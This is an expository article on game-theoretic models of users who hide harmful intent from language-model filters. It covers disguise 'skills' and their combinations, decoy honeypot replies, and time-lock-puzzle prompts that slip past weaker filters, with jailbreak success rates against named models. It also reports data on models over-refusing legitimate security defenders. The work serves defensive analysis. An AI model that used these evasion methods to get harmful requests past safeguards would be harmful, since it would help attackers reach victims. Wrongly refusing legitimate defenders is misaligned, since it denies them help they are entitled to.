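# Game-theoretic models of concealed intent in the misuse of language models

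## Modelling hidden purpose as a game

Game-theoretic models of concealed intent describe a contest between the company that runs a language model and a user who wants the model's help with something harmful and hides that purpose. A language model is a program that answers written requests, or prompts, with text or computer code. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It fits this problem because neither side can choose well without considering the other. The company sets rules about what the model will answer, and a user with something to hide words his prompts with those rules in mind.

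*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly acts against that intent. Below, a misuser is a user who wants help with something harmful and hides that purpose. A legitimate user has an acceptable purpose, but their requests may look exactly like a misuser's.

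### One request, two senders

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which is used throughout this discussion. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't intend. Suppose a firm hires a security tester to find such flaws so that it can repair them, and an attacker who has copied the same code from the firm's server wants to break in. Both paste the same files and type the same sentence. The only word that bears on purpose is "my", and the attacker can type it as easily as the tester.

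The provider also cannot write an answer that helps the tester but not the burglar, because both need an accurate list of flaws.

Asking users for a reason reveals little more about their intent. Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance for its Claude models that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves. Under that guidance, such claims still carry some weight, since they can make a harmful reading more or less likely and can shift responsibility onto a user who lies. But if a particular reason reliably persuaded the model to help, users with harmful aims would give that reason.

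Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show how a filter that relies on stated purpose can fail. They wrote two requests for identical actions with different opening words, and three leading models refused one and complied with the other. They propose ignoring the stated purpose and grading the technical content by how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how bad that attack would be, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. This ranks requests sensibly. For example, a scan for flaws gets a lower grade than a scan plus a working attack on whatever it finds. But the method cannot distinguish a security tester from an attacker, because their requests have the same content and so get the same grade.

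The difference between legitimate and malicious requests lies outside the text. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic distinguishes them by who is doing the work and under what authorization. OpenAI likewise treats "dual-use" activity, which serves both attack and defence, as abuse when someone carries it out with malicious intent. Both companies' rules therefore depend on facts they cannot directly observe.

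### What the provider can observe

A filter is whatever determines whether the model answers or refuses a request. It may be the model's own trained tendency to refuse, a separate program that classifies prompts or responses, or both. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training alone does not yet prevent all misuse, and separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models. These classifiers add delay and require more compute. One alternative that requires less compute is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations instead of the text.

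*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a misuse monitor by the part of the record it receives, how often it checks, and the rule that turns what it receives into a suspicion score. The monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

An input classifier has the least information, because it receives only the prompt, before the model answers. An output classifier receives the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an exchange classifier, which receives both the prompt and the response, on the reasoning that an obscure answer is easier to recognise beside its question. The version it tests costs about 50 per cent more to run than the older pair of separate classifiers. It does not help distinguish the tester from the burglar, since their prompts are the same and the responses may be too.

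A longer view gives more evidence of intent, because the burglar may ask later in a conversation for things that a tester would not need, and a pattern may emerge over the life of an account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, for its Astra model, the company combines trained refusals and classifiers with offline detection, which runs after the event. Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk meet broader refusals, and its monitors take in more context for them. Anthropic combines classifiers with human review and, for a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, built an option to switch the tool off for accounts showing signs of misuse. Evidence from history can come too late to prevent harm, since a reviewer who recognises the burglar a week later cannot take back the list of flaws.

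The remaining source of evidence is the user's identity, which is the only one that does not depend on what the user types. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a prompt is refused when it comes from an ordinary account but gets working code when it comes from the account of a defender the company has vetted.

### The parts of the game

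The players are the provider and the user. The user has a type, which in game theory means something a player knows about himself that the other player does not. Here the type is the user's purpose, which makes him either a tester or a burglar.

The user can send the request plainly, disguise it, or not send it. A disguise has a concealment cost, which includes effort, money and any loss in the usefulness of the answer. The provider can answer, refuse, or choose something in between. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, for instance, describes sending suspicious requests for GPT‑5.3‑Codex to an older, less capable model, which gives a weaker answer.

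A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Suppose the provider gains 1 for every tester it answers, loses 50 for every burglar it answers, and gets 0 for a refusal. These figures are invented, and the real ones are hard to obtain. Linder and colleagues point out that security help benefits a wide population of defenders, while a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. The loss of 50 per burglar may therefore be an average over many burglars who achieve nothing and one who shuts down a hospital.

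A belief is the probability the provider assigns to each type. Before the provider has any evidence, the natural belief is the base rate, the share of requests (or users) that are harmful. The provider has to estimate this rate, and its own records are a poor guide because they miss the misusers who hide best.

Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask what response would be best for all of them together. This thought experiment combines beliefs with payoffs, and it treats a response as a policy because every sender gets the same one. With 10 burglars among the 1,000 senders and the payoffs above, answering yields 990 − 500 = 490, and refusing yields 0. If the loss from each burglar is 200 instead of 50, answering yields 990 − 2,000 = −1,010, and the provider should refuse even though its belief about the senders hasn't changed. This is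 why Anthropic can say that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them for harm, and perform others even if most senders mean ill.

### Equilibrium, chance and the order of moves

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose the provider loses 50 when it answers a burglar. Both types send the plain request and the provider answers. The tester and the burglar both get what they want, and the provider's payoff would fall from 490 to 0 if it refused, so no one has a reason to change strategy. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types behave alike, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which type they are. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily desirable, as this case shows, because the burglar gets his list.

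In a separating equilibrium, a user's behaviour reveals their type. Suppose the provider answers only users who supply a document proving that the code's owner authorised the work. The tester already has this document. If forging it is more trouble than the list is worth to the burglar, he stays away, so anyone who supplies it is a tester. The equilibrium fails once forgery becomes easy enough to be worthwhile for him.

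Some contests have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Suppose a review team can read either the day's conversations or the night's, but not both. If it always reads the day's, the misuser works at night until the team switches, and then he moves to the day. Each side can instead use a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities. If the team tosses a coin to pick day or night, the misuser faces an even chance of discovery whenever he works. He must randomise too, or the team would learn his habits.

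The review example is zero-sum if the provider loses exactly what the misuser gains. Zero-sum games are easier to solve, but they leave out the tester. If the provider's only aim were to minimise what misusers gain, it could simply refuse every request. Including legitimate users makes the game non-zero-sum, because some outcomes are worse for everyone. For example, a filter might turn testers away while burglars still get past it with extra effort.

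The order of moves also matters. In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the provider commits to a policy and users respond to it. In a finite zero-sum game, the order doesn't change the value of the game, provided that the first mover may randomise and keeps the result of each draw secret. In other games, commitment can help the provider considerably. For example, reading conversations costs money, and if the threat of review keeps misusers away, the readers find nothing. A provider free to change its policy would then be tempted to stop reading, and a misuser who foresaw this would not be deterred.

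The assumption of commitment fits a deployed filter fairly well, since the provider trains it and turns it on before users arrive, but the commitment is temporary. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier for its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within weeks of a report of a gap in the existing safeguards. The Stackelberg model fits the period between one such repair and the next.

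### Counting a filter's mistakes

Four quantities describe a filter's performance. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive in a day, 100 of them are harmful, and the filter refuses everything it flags. The counts below are again invented.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

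The base rate of harmful requests is 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, here 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 per cent. Even at this rate, the filter turns away more than five legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a flag should change the provider's belief about a sender.

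The threshold is the risk score above which the filter refuses a request. Lowering it makes the filter refuse more harmful requests, but also more legitimate ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for a band of probably benign requests that its classifiers block on purpose, and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Pramod and colleagues propose keeping the false-positive rate below 10 per cent and catching as many harmful requests as possible within that limit. On the traffic in the table, a rate of 10 per cent would mean refusing 990 legitimate requests a day. They also warn that misuse is rare in real traffic but common in the datasets researchers use for testing. If the requests are otherwise similar, the filter's two rates are the same in both settings, because each concerns only one kind of request, but the counts differ. With 10 harmful requests a day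 instead of 100, the same filter would stop 9 of them and still refuse about 500 legitimate ones.

False positives fall unevenly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems and found 291 refusals, or 12.2 per cent. All were false positives, because every prompt came from a defender. Prompts containing words such as "exploit" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for equivalent prompts without them. These rates matter to the tester because they describe people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, but they are not estimates for the general public.

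A filter's detection rate also depends on how misusers respond to it. Those who learn which requests fail will send others, so the 90 per cent rate may fall even if the filter doesn't change. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, because a real adversary can always be more inventive than a fixed set of examples.

### Blocked, deterred or displaced

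A provider blocks individual requests, but deterrence and displacement are decisions by the person who sends them. If the burglar is refused nine times and gets his list on the tenth attempt, the provider can report nine blocks even though it has not prevented him from getting the list.

Let *q* be the burglar's chance of getting the answer, *g* its worth to him, and *c* everything he loses by trying, including the effort of concealment and any punishment he expects. An attempt is worth *qg* − *c*. With *q* at 0.1, *g* at 100 and *c* at 5, it is worth 5, and he tries. If a better filter raises *c* to 15, an attempt is worth −5, and he leaves this provider alone. If every alternative is also worth less than zero, he gives up on using a model for burglary and is a deterred misuser. If another system offers him a net gain of 3, he uses that one, and the provider has displaced him. Displacing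 him takes a smaller increase in *c* than deterring him. With *c* at 8, an attempt here is still worth 2, but he moves to the system that offers 3.

A provider sees the same drop in harmful requests whether a misuser gives up, goes elsewhere, or finds a disguise that works. These outcomes are very different for the intended victim. A provider that counts only harm done through its own model will overrate a filter that mostly sends people elsewhere.

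How much displacement matters depends on how good the alternatives are. After the report about Fable 5, Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones, including models from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the gap was minor, and the test shows only that substitutes existed, not that any attacker turned to one. Still, it suggests that a refusal from the strongest model barely hinders an attacker looking for ordinary flaws like these. An attacker looking for flaws that only the strongest model can find would be worse off with a substitute.

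Each game below adds to the one before it. The simplest, from *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025), has only a misuser and a filter of limited capacity, with zero-sum payoffs. The next adds legitimate users and the harm of wrongly refusing them. Misusers then adapt to the threshold and must spend effort on disguising their requests. After that, a user may send many requests that are harmless alone but harmful together (a mosaic), and the provider may review accounts and punish misuse. The games then add time, with misusers searching for weaknesses while the provider repairs them. The last adds proof of identity, which lets the tester give evidence of his purpose beyond the wording of his request.

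## A filter with limited capacity against many disguises

*Concealment of Intent* models a misuser who can disguise a harmful request in many ways and a provider whose filter can't detect all of them. Wu, Umrawal and Varshney conclude that the misuser has a built-in advantage, and that the provider can remove most of it by misleading the misuser about where the filter is weak. A 2026 follow-up corrects an error in their formula for the advantage. Both conclusions survive, but the first depends on whether defending against one disguise does little to defend against the others, and the second depends on whether the misuser stays misled.

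### Where to make the filter strong

Suppose 60 per cent of a provider's misusers want help breaking into computers, 30 per cent want help with fraud, and 10 per cent want help with sabotage. Each can use any of four disguises. A disguise, which the paper calls a "skill", changes the form of the request so that the filter misses its purpose but the answer is still useful.

That makes twelve pairs of purpose and disguise. For each pair, the filter has an accuracy between 0 and 1, the chance that it catches that purpose in that disguise. The provider chooses these accuracies, but their sum can't exceed a fixed capacity. With a capacity of 2, the filter can catch two of the pairs every time and miss the other ten, or catch each of the twelve one time in six, or the provider can divide the capacity in some other way.

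In the paper's notation, *p*(*i*) is the probability of purpose *i*, |*S*| is the number of disguises in the set *S*, *a*(*i*,*s*) is the accuracy against purpose *i* in disguise *s*, and *c* is the capacity. The misuser's payoff is 1 if his request gets through and 0 if the filter catches it, and the provider loses whatever the misuser gains. The value of the game is the misuser's average payoff when both sides play as well as they can, which is also the share of harmful requests that get through. It ranges from 0 with a perfect filter to 1 with a useless one.

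The paper assumes that the misuser knows where the filter is weakest and exploits it. If the provider puts both units of capacity on two of the burglars' disguises, the burglars use the other two, and the provider has wasted its capacity. It therefore has to defend against each purpose evenly across all four disguises, so each extra 10 percentage points of detection against burglars takes 0.4 units. The misuser then has no reason to prefer one disguise, and in equilibrium he picks among them at random, because the provider could move capacity to any disguise he favoured.

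### How to divide the capacity among purposes

The provider still has to decide how much capacity to spend on each purpose. Let *q*(*i*) be the share it spends on purpose *i*. Spread evenly over the disguises, this gives an accuracy of *q*(*i*)*c*/|*S*| against each one, so the filter catches this share of all harmful requests:

(*c*/|*S*|) × Σ *p*(*i*)*q*(*i*)

The proof in *Concealment of Intent* is sound up to this point. The paper then claims that the sum is largest when *q* equals *p*, meaning that the provider divides its filtering capacity among the purposes in proportion to how common each one is. That gives a value of 1 − (*c*/|*S*|) × Σ *p*(*i*)², which is 0.77 in the example.

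But the provider can do better. The sum is a weighted average of the probabilities, with the provider's shares as the weights, and a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest number. So the provider should devote all its capacity to burglars.

| Purpose | Probability | Accuracy with a proportional split | Accuracy with everything on burglars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Burglary | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
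| Fraud | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Share of requests that get through | | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The correct value is 1 − (*c*/|*S*|) × max *p*(*i*), as long as the capacity is no larger than the number of disguises. With more capacity, the provider stops every burglar and uses the rest on the next most common purpose. The two formulas agree only when all the purposes are equally common.

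Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, state the corrected formula as a theorem. They also simulated a game with six purposes, 30 disguises and a filter capacity of 10, in which the provider kept adjusting its filter and the misuser always chose the weakest point. After 12,000 rounds, the provider was devoting nearly all its capacity to the most common purpose, spread evenly across the disguises, and the misuser's payoff had settled close to the formula's value. The simulation is a good check on the algebra, but it isn't evidence about real filters, because the simulated players followed the rules of the game.

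The error changes the value by only 0.07 here, but it changes the advice a lot. Leaving fraud and sabotage completely undefended would probably be reckless in practice. The result depends partly on counting every success equally. The paper allows for purposes of unequal importance by including importance in *p*(*i*). If one act of sabotage counted for 20 times as much as the others, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 2.0, and the provider should devote all its capacity to stopping saboteurs instead. However, the paper measures importance by what the misuser gains, and a victim may lose far more than that.

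The result also depends on misusers being unable to change their purpose. If they could, they would abandon any purpose the provider defended, so the provider would have to spread its two units over all twelve pairs, and the value would be 0.83. Wu and colleagues show that the value is the same when the purposes are equally common, which is the worst case for the provider.

### Why more disguises help the misuser

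Both formulas divide the capacity by the number of disguises. With eight disguises instead of four, the correct value rises from 0.70 to 0.85, and with 40 it is 0.97. Misusers can also combine disguises, and ten of them make 45 pairs or 120 sets of three. Wu and colleagues conclude that the provider will fail completely as the combinations multiply, and that it can't solve the problem just by adding capacity. (With only ten basic disguises, the number of combinations peaks at 252, for sets of five. So complete failure also requires a growing supply of basic disguises.)

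Adding capacity also has diminishing returns. In the example, each of the first four units stops 15 per cent of all harmful requests. Each of the next four, which the provider assigns to fraud, stops 7.5 per cent, and each of the last four stops 2.5 per cent.

I think the weakest part of this argument is the assumption that effort against one disguise gives no help at all against the others.

A filter that has learned to recognise burglary in one disguise may well recognise it in a similar one. The 2026 paper adds this carry-over to the game. Suppose each unit used on one disguise counts as half a unit against each of the other three. Then 1.6 units are enough to stop every burglar, and the remaining 0.4 stop a quarter of the fraudsters. The value falls from 0.70 to 0.325. If each unit counted fully against every disguise, one unit would stop everyone with a given purpose, and the value would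 be 0.10 however many disguises there were.

The relevant number is therefore the number of disguises unfamiliar to the filter, which may be much smaller than the number a misuser can invent. Wu and colleagues assume that work against one disguise gives only limited protection against others, so the provider can't defend once and cover everything. But their formal condition is weaker and would still allow a single general defence. It caps the total help that defence against each disguise can get from effort spent on all of them, but not the number of disguises that one piece of work can help defend against.

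In the follow-up, a disguise can also make the answer less useful. If each added layer reduces the answer's usefulness, and enough layers make it worthless, some finite number of layers is best for the misuser. Suppose the filter catches 60 per cent of requests with one of ten disguises, and each layer removes a fifth of the answer's remaining usefulness. With one layer, the answer's expected usefulness to the misuser is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. With two layers it rises to about 0.55, because the filter's capacity is spread over 45 combinations, but with three it falls to 0.49. Wu and colleagues infer that providers should concentrate their testing on moderately disguised requests and worry less about extremely obscure ones.

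### Misleading the misuser with decoys

The provider can make the misuser believe that the filter is weak where it is strong, instead of adding capacity. It might appear to accept a harmful request but return a harmless, uninformative answer. The misuser concludes that his disguise works and keeps using it, so the provider has to guard only that one disguise for each purpose. In the example, one unit of capacity now stops every burglar and the other stops every fraudster. Only the saboteurs get through, and the value falls from 0.70 to 0.10.

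In general, the provider stops as many purposes as it has units of capacity, starting with the most common, and any leftover fraction of a unit stops that fraction of the next purpose. The number of disguises no longer affects how many purposes it can stop. Without decoys, the provider would need eight units to reduce the value to 0.10, so deception multiplies its effective capacity by four, the number of disguises.

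*Concealment of Intent* proves that decoys never leave the provider worse off, but it compares them with a value from the wrong formula. The claim is still true with the correct formula. An honest filter needs |*S*| units of capacity to stop a purpose completely, while a filter with a successful decoy needs one. Wu and colleagues prove this in the follow-up. They also prove that no other use of the same capacity could catch more, because stopping a purpose takes at least one unit.

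The proof assumes that the misuser believes the decoy. A deceived misuser would gain by switching disguises, so the outcome isn't an equilibrium in the usual sense, although the papers call it one. A misuser who ignored every sign of weakness and picked among the four disguises at random would get through at least 70 per cent of the time, however the provider used its two units. The whole improvement from 0.70 to 0.10 therefore depends on the misuser believing the decoy.

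A misuser who recognises the decoys gets through every time, because the provider has left the other three disguises unguarded. If a share *d* of misusers are deceived and the rest see through the decoys, the value is 1 − 0.9*d*. Decoys then beat the honest filter if they deceive more than a third of misusers, which doesn't seem impossible. But the misusers who see through them may be the most capable and able to do the most harm. The type of request also matters, because a burglar with a false list of flaws can test each one against his copy of the code, whereas someone who can't easily check an answer may believe it for much longer.

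Defenders of computer networks have long used decoys called honeypots. According to *Let Them Steal* (2026), most earlier honeypots in machine learning detect or prove the theft of a model after it has succeeded, while the paper's method is meant to divert the thief during the attempt. *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games* models attackers who know that a network contains decoys. Decoys that such attackers can't distinguish from real objects are hard to make, so the defender in that game can use resources to alter the decoys, the real objects, or both. For a language model, altering the real objects would mean making good answers look more like false ones, which would harm legitimate users.

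Several recent systems apply the idea to language models. *HoneyTrap* (2026) instructs one component to convince the misuser that he is about to succeed, using replies that are technical and very detailed but contain nothing important. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) trains a separate "bait model", which also asks follow-up questions that encourage the user to reveal his purpose. It scores each decoy on whether it looks valuable to an attacker and whether it gives anyone dangerous information they could act on. These aims conflict because the easiest way to make a false answer convincing is to include some truth.

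### What a false answer costs a legitimate user

A security tester who gets a refusal at least knows that she has to look elsewhere. If the filter wrongly flags her and the provider sends a decoy, she gets a plausible list of flaws that don't exist, and the real ones stay open. Wu and colleagues suggest that a decoy could resemble a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces by accident, so that the misuser can't tell which he has received, but then the tester can't tell either.

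To protect legitimate users, the system in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) writes a false answer only when the model has already refused the request. These decoys therefore don't affect anyone who would otherwise have received help, but they make things worse for legitimate users whom the model refuses by mistake. In the competition for defenders that *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined, a system like this could have turned 291 mistaken refusals into false answers.

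In the invented day of traffic in the previous section, the filter flagged 5.5 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Replacing every refusal with a decoy would be worthwhile only if the benefit of deceiving a misuser instead of refusing him were at least 5.5 times the harm of deceiving a legitimate user. With a tenth as many harmful requests, the benefit would have to be about 55 times the harm. A provider could reserve decoys for requests that are almost certainly harmful, but those are likely to be the least well disguised.

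### Experiments on older models

Wu and colleagues tested their attack with 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public set of tests for attacks on models' safeguards. Their main score is the share of attempts that got past the filter and produced an answer at least somewhat useful for the harmful purpose. The filter combined each model's own refusals with a judge, Llama-3-70B, that read the prompt and the response. The first four results in the table also appear in *Concealment of Intent*, and the last two are from the follow-up. The final column is calculated from the other two.

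| Model | Undetected and helpful | Reduction with decoys | Remaining score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Vicuna | 0.21 | 52% | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 71% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.31 |
| Llama-4 | 0.41 | 66% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 60% | 0.19 |

These results predate much stronger models, and the tests used a general-purpose model as the judge instead of the specialised classifiers that now protect the most capable systems. The similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 suggest that a newer model alone didn't solve the problem, but they can't show whether filters improved, because the judge stayed the same.

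A score of 0.52 means that about half the attempts got an answer rated at least slightly helpful, not necessarily a dangerous one. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a success, including "slightly helpful, vague or indirect". Based on the reported averages, GPT-4's successful answers had a mean rating of about 2.5. One older attack succeeded against GPT-4 only 20 per cent of the time, but its successful answers averaged about 3.7. The newer attack evaded the filter more often but got less helpful answers when it succeeded, which fits the idea that disguising a request makes the answer less useful.

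The rater also made mistakes. It matched human judgments 89 per cent of the time and rated 12 per cent of unhelpful answers as helpful. If that 12 per cent rate carried over, completely useless answers that all passed the filter would still score 0.12, which is nearly half of Llama-2's score but a much smaller part of GPT-4's.

In the decoy experiments, the researchers forced the attack to use the pairs of purpose and disguise that the filter already handled best. This is an easier test than deceiving a real misuser, and it shows how much a provider gains if deception always works. A real provider could do better than this by strengthening the filter at its decoys, but it would do worse whenever a misuser recognized them. The experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

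The researchers also varied the number of disguises, which is the closest they come to testing the formula. Against GPT-3.5, the score was 0.20 with two disguises, 0.31 with five and 0.45 with ten. If the unknown capacity is chosen to match the first result, the formula predicts 0.68 for five disguises and 0.84 for ten. Combining two disguises at a time, which makes 45 possible pairs, raised the score to 0.50, but the formula predicts 0.96. The formula correctly predicts that the score rises with more disguises, but it greatly overestimates the increase.

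In the game, more disguises help the misuser because the provider has to spread the same capacity more thinly. In the experiment, the filter was fixed and didn't become worse at catching the first two disguises when the attacker got eight more. He had more options, some of which happened to work better. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that variety helps misusers, but it doesn't test whether a filter must divide a limited capacity among disguises.

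### Is a filter's capacity really limited?

Real filters have no setting that trades accuracy on one disguise for accuracy on another at a fixed rate. Wu and colleagues use capacity to stand for several practical limits, including the cost of training data, the time and computing power available per request, and the usefulness a model loses when it becomes more cautious. Providers do face these limits, but the claim that they prevent a filter from catching everything needs support.

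In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim for filters that are separate from the model and run much faster than it does. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that the sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. A misuser could hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and use the puzzle to generate an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle from the prompt, open it and follow the instruction. A filter without that much time can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, so it must either let the harmful prompt through or refuse innocent prompts too.

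The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These cryptographic assumptions are standard but unproven. The proof shows only that some models are impossible to protect in this way. It uses a model constructed with a special mode for opening the puzzles, and the paper doesn't claim that any deployed model has one. The paper considers such a model because an outside body might want to filter a system without knowing how it works inside, and that filter would have to be safe for every possible model.

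Ball and colleagues prove a second result about filters that read the model's answer. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only for harm that is too difficult for the filter to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that a filter on the output is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is probably easier to recognise in working attack code than in such a business plan.

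Their experiments show that small filters miss a lot in practice. Of 1,097 prompts written to defeat safeguards, Llama Guard 2 let 34 per cent through and ShieldGemma let 79 per cent through. When the researchers put the prompts into forms that took extra computation to read, the figure for Llama Guard rose to between 66 and 88 per cent, depending on the form. The figure for ShieldGemma hardly changed for one form and rose to 92 per cent for another. These filters have 8 billion and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so they are poor evidence about the larger classifiers that a leading provider could run. The results do show that a misuser can exploit a gap in computing power between the filter and the model.

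This supports the premise of limited capacity only in part. If the filter is much weaker than the model, there may be harmful prompts that it can't catch. But it doesn't follow that its accuracies add up to a fixed total, or that its performance falls in proportion to the number of disguises. The proof also suggests remedies that the capacity game doesn't include. A provider can use as much computation for the filter as for the model, in which case the first result no longer applies. It can also use the probes described earlier, which read the model's internal activations. These can need little extra computation because the model has already processed the prompt. Neither result covers such probes, but that doesn't guarantee that they work.

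### Free attempts and missing users

In this game, a misuser caught by the filter gets 0, the same as if he had stayed away, so he always has a reason to try, and to try again if he is caught. With a capacity of 2 and no decoys, a burglar gets through half the time and the others always do. If the filter's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, a second attempt raises the overall share who succeed from 0.70 to 0.85, and a third raises it to 0.925. A ban or other penalty could change his incentives, but this game doesn't include one.

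The game has no legitimate users either, so only the cap on capacity stops the provider from refusing every request. In reality, a provider often holds back because of the number of testers it would have to turn away. Wu and colleagues include this loss of usefulness among the reasons why capacity is limited. But because the cap is a fixed number, the game can't be used to work out how many testers the provider should refuse in order to stop one more burglar.

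## Deciding whom to serve with an imperfect detector

Once the game includes legitimate users, refusing everyone denies them help, so the provider needs a way to decide which requests to answer. It can rely on users' stated purposes or on a filter that sometimes makes mistakes. The provider learns little from stated purposes if misusers can claim the same ones. It should follow the filter only when the harm from serving a misuser falls within a certain range, which it can calculate using Bayes' rule. The same filter can therefore be very useful for requests about one subject and make no difference for requests about another.

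### Why a stated purpose carries so little information

Suppose the provider adds a tick box labelled "I am authorised to test this code". Ticking it takes no effort, and nobody checks whether the claim is true. Game theorists call a message like this cheap talk, because it affects the players' payoffs only through the listener's response.

Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar things. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. The sender might be a manager who knows what a project will cost and wants a slightly larger budget than the finance office would choose. In equilibrium, the manager reveals only a range that contains the true cost. The more similar the two sides' preferences, the better the finance office does. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum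 to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct.)

The provider and the burglar have no such common ground, since the burglar wants an answer and the provider wants to refuse him. The tester wants an answer too. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, studied this kind of sender, who wants the same thing whatever the truth is, and found that the sender can gain credibility by making self-serving information less precise. But this doesn't help users when the provider can only answer or refuse.

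To see why, suppose the provider would refuse everyone if there were no box. In equilibrium, users who tick the box and users who don't must have the same chance of an answer, or everyone would choose the better option. At least one group must contain as large a share of burglars as the whole population, so the provider refuses that group and must therefore refuse the other too. The same reasoning shows that if the provider would answer everyone without the box, it still answers everyone with it.

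A claim can be somewhat informative before misusers learn which claims work. Suppose 90 per cent of testers tick the box and only 30 per cent of burglars do. A tick then divides the odds that a user is a burglar by three. But if the provider starts answering everyone who ticks, the other burglars have a reason to tick too, and once they do, a tick is no longer evidence that a user is a tester.

An admission of bad intent is good evidence because it goes against the sender's interest, but only careless misusers make one. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but not if he adds that he wants to kill his sister with it. Claude can stay wary even if he then claims to be joking.

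Under Anthropic's guidance, how far Claude should trust a claim that helps the sender depends on the possible harm. Claude should usually believe a user who says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses, unless something makes her claim implausible. But Claude can refuse a request that would do enough harm if the claim were false, even if the person is honest. For these requests, the guidance matches the cheap-talk model, in which the provider should ignore the claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies the case where lying is a burden to the sender, which makes claims more informative. Requiring proof of identity can create such a burden.

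### A signalling game with a detector

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect lie detector to cheap talk. The model comes from network security, and in the main example the deceiver is the defender. She knows whether each machine on her network is a production system, which real users need, or a honeypot, meant to fool attackers. Production systems are normally busy and honeypots are normally idle, but she can make either look like the other. An attacker sees how busy a machine looks, may notice signs of fakery, and then attacks or withdraws.

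The type θ is 0 for a production system and 1 for a honeypot. The message *m* is 0 if the machine looks busy and 1 if it looks idle, so the message is honest when *m* equals θ. The detector raises an alarm with probability β if the message is dishonest (the detection rate) and α if it is honest (the false-positive rate). The attacker combines the message, the alarm and the prior share of honeypots into a belief about the machine.

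The attacker wants to attack production systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender always wants him to guess wrong. There is no separating equilibrium, because if every machine looked like what it was, the attacker would always guess right, and the defender would gain by disguising some of them. The equilibrium therefore depends on the share of honeypots. The ranges in this table are for a detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, and an attacker who gains 15 from guessing right instead of wrong about a production system and 22 about a honeypot.

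| Share of honeypots | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9% | Makes all machines look busy, or all look idle | Always attacks |
| 9–19% | Makes all machines look busy | Always attacks |
| 19–67% | Randomises | Uses the alarm, and sometimes randomises |
| 67–83% | Makes all machines look idle | Always withdraws |
| Over 83% | Makes all machines look busy, or all look idle | Always withdraws |

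Near either end of the table, one kind of machine is so common that an alarm wouldn't change the attacker's decision. Suppose 10 per cent of machines are honeypots and they all look busy. An alarm raises the probability that a machine is a honeypot from 10 to 25 per cent, but with these payoffs the attacker withdraws only if that probability is above about 41 per cent, so he attacks anyway.

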